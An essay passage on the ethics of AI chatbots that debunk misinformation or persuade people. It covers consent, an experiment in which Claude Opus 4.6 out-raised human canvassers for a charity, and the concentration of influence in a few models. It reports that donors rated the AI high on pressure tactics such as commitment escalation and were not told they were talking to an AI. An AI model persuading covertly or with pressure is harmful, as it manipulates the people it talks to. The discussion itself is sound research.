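Philosophers disagree about who may interfere with the information people receive. Goldman gives this role to experts, a view that Croce rejects in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*. But Goldman also saw "historical reasons for being very cautious about state control of information". Aird takes this concern further. He argues that only governments and very large companies can keep misinformation away from whole populations, but that people should least want these institutions to hold such power. He concludes that the remedy is effective but nobody can safely use it.

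Aird is writing about censorship and bans, but a debunking chatbot doesn't stop anyone from reading anything. It also takes fewer resources. A few academics opened DebunkBot to the public, although they used a model from OpenAI. But only a company such as Google or Meta can put corrections in front of millions of people who haven't asked for them, so Aird's puzzle still applies to uninvited corrections.

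Philosophers seem to have written little about AI debunking in these terms. The closest recent work is *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), which warns that nudging people on the scale AI makes possible could turn mild paternalism into soft totalitarianism. It recommends AI that asks good questions and lets people reach their own conclusions.

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that prompted conspiracy believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their beliefs. The believers' conviction weakened, but so did the conviction of people who reflected without a chatbot. The operator of such a chatbot can run it without knowing whether every theory is true, but still has to choose whom to question. Someone who rightly trusts vaccines might become less sure after the same prompts.

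### What have people agreed to?

A visitor to the DebunkBot website chooses to go there and can close the page. In Walsh's *MIT study*, Rand, who was then at MIT, described several ways of reaching other people, which differ in how much choice they give them. They include the search summaries and social media replies proposed in the 2024 study. He also suggested posting an invitation on forums such as Reddit, perhaps as a challenge to convince the AI that you are right. He thought that if social media companies found and answered conspiracy posts themselves, they might persuade an account's followers as well as its owner.

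People who accept the challenge on Reddit have agreed to an argument. Someone who types "was the moon landing faked" into a search engine has asked for an accurate answer but hasn't agreed to a debate. Someone who posts on social media has asked for neither, and nor have his followers. It isn't wrong to reply to him without his permission, since people who post in public can expect others to disagree. But a platform's own chatbot is harder for him to avoid than a single human critic, and it can answer every post he writes.

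A short note attached to a post is less intrusive than a three-round argument, and readers can ignore it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI fact-checking could build on the community notes on X, which quickly add context to viral claims. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so no single authority decides what needs correcting.

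It isn't always clear what people have to consent to. Jackson gives the example of a student who changes her mind after reading a library book. She never consented to the author writing it, but she chose to read it, and that seems to be enough. Someone who opens a general-purpose chatbot has chosen to have a conversation, but not to be the target of a persuasion campaign.

One solution is for the chatbot to ask users what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, calls this a "consent check" and gives the example of asking whether someone wants advice "or just a sounding board". The check is meaningful only if the chatbot accepts a refusal and is honest about what it plans to do. People in *Just the Facts* agreed to talk to a "neutral" AI, but that did not mean they agreed to let it change their minds.

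### Raising money with AI

Hardly anyone objects to raising money for children in need, so fundraising for them shows which worries about persuasion remain when people agree about the cause. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a typed conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group talked to an AI about an unrelated topic.

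Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence gap is more certain (range 11.3 to 18.1). Having to type probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage. In an earlier experiment on policy issues, the AI was no more persuasive than trained debaters once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

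In many ways this result looks beneficial. A reputable charity received more money, the donors were free to keep their bonus, and the AI had instructions to persuade them with facts. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones.

But a fraudster could give the same instructions to a chatbot that raises money for an invented charity. Participants had consented to take part in a study, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Donors rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods the researchers asked about, including commitment escalation, which usually means getting someone to agree to something small and then asking for more. The researchers warn that the uniformly higher ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so the ratings don't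 show that the AI applied pressure, but they don't rule it out.

It is also unclear whether the donors were glad to have given. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 to keep or donate, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. That could mean people were content to have given once, or that they had felt pushed the first time. The experiment also offered only one charity, so it can't show whether the donations added to people's giving or replaced gifts to other good causes.

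The result is evidence of both a benefit and a hazard, because the donations to Save the Children were probably a small good, but the ability that produced them would be dangerous in a swindler's hands. If the money had gone to a political party or a campaign about abortion, people would disagree about whether the outcome was good, even if the conversations were equally fair. Whatever the cause, it is reasonable to expect an AI fundraiser to say that it is an AI and whom it is raising money for.

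### When millions of people hear the same correction

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns and governments might have the best systems to themselves. Even if everyone had access to the same systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions their models will argue for. Models already differ in this. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 almost always agreed. Few people would object to a model refusing to spread conspiracy theories, but a company could make the same kind of choice about tax or immigration.

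Reliance on a few models also changes how mistakes spread. Suppose a million people each ask an adviser the same 100 factual questions, and every adviser is right 95 per cent of the time. If each person has a different adviser, and the advisers err independently, about 50,000 people get the wrong answer to any given question and the other 950,000 could correct them. If everyone asks the same model, the total number of wrong answers is the same, but everyone is wrong on the same five questions, and asking a friend doesn't help because the friend has asked the same model.

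The actual situation is somewhere between these extremes. Human advisers often repeat one another's mistakes, and people can choose among several companies' models, whose accuracy varied widely in the policy experiments. Still, copies of one model can easily repeat the same error, as Gemini did about the killing of Charlie Kirk. A company can at least correct its model for everyone at once, which is impossible with a million separate advisers.

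But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use the term "belief offloading" for relying on an AI system to form and maintain one's beliefs. The more people do this, the fewer are left to catch the system's errors. Talking to a debunking chatbot doesn't seem to prepare people to catch them, since participants in the study by Rani and colleagues got no better at judging news on their own. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

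A single conversation may do little lasting damage. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Changing public opinion would probably take repeated conversations, which people who use one assistant every day already have.

Accurate corrections can still tilt a debate. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), fact-checkers concentrate on the public claims they consider worth checking rather than examining a random sample. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it means the choice of targets depends on their judgement. An AI that corrected every false claim by one party and none by its rival could be right every time and still help the rival win an election.

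### Leaving falsehoods alone

Leaving falsehoods uncorrected can also harm people. According to Aird, the theory that 5G masts spread COVID-19 led to more than a hundred incidents in Britain in April 2020 in which people vandalised masts or harassed telecoms workers. Aird also thinks it plausible that false beliefs about the virus prolonged the pandemic and caused many unnecessary deaths. An engineer whom a believer might attack has good reason to want that belief corrected. Correcting it for the engineer's sake is not paternalistic, because the purpose is to protect the engineer rather than to improve the believer's mind.

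A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot can't avoid deciding which persuasion is beneficial. If a user writes that the phone mast outside his window is giving people COVID-19, the chatbot can agree, disagree or change the subject, and each response may affect what he does next. Honestly correcting someone who raised the subject himself interferes with him very little, while agreeing to please him could put other people at risk.

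The case for correcting people who haven't asked is weaker, and it depends on how much harm the belief does as well as how certain the facts are. The evidence for the moon landings is overwhelming, but doubting them harms hardly anyone, so there is little reason to correct doubters who haven't asked. The case is much stronger for a false rumour about the measles vaccine during an outbreak, because people who believe it may put other people's children at risk as well as their own.
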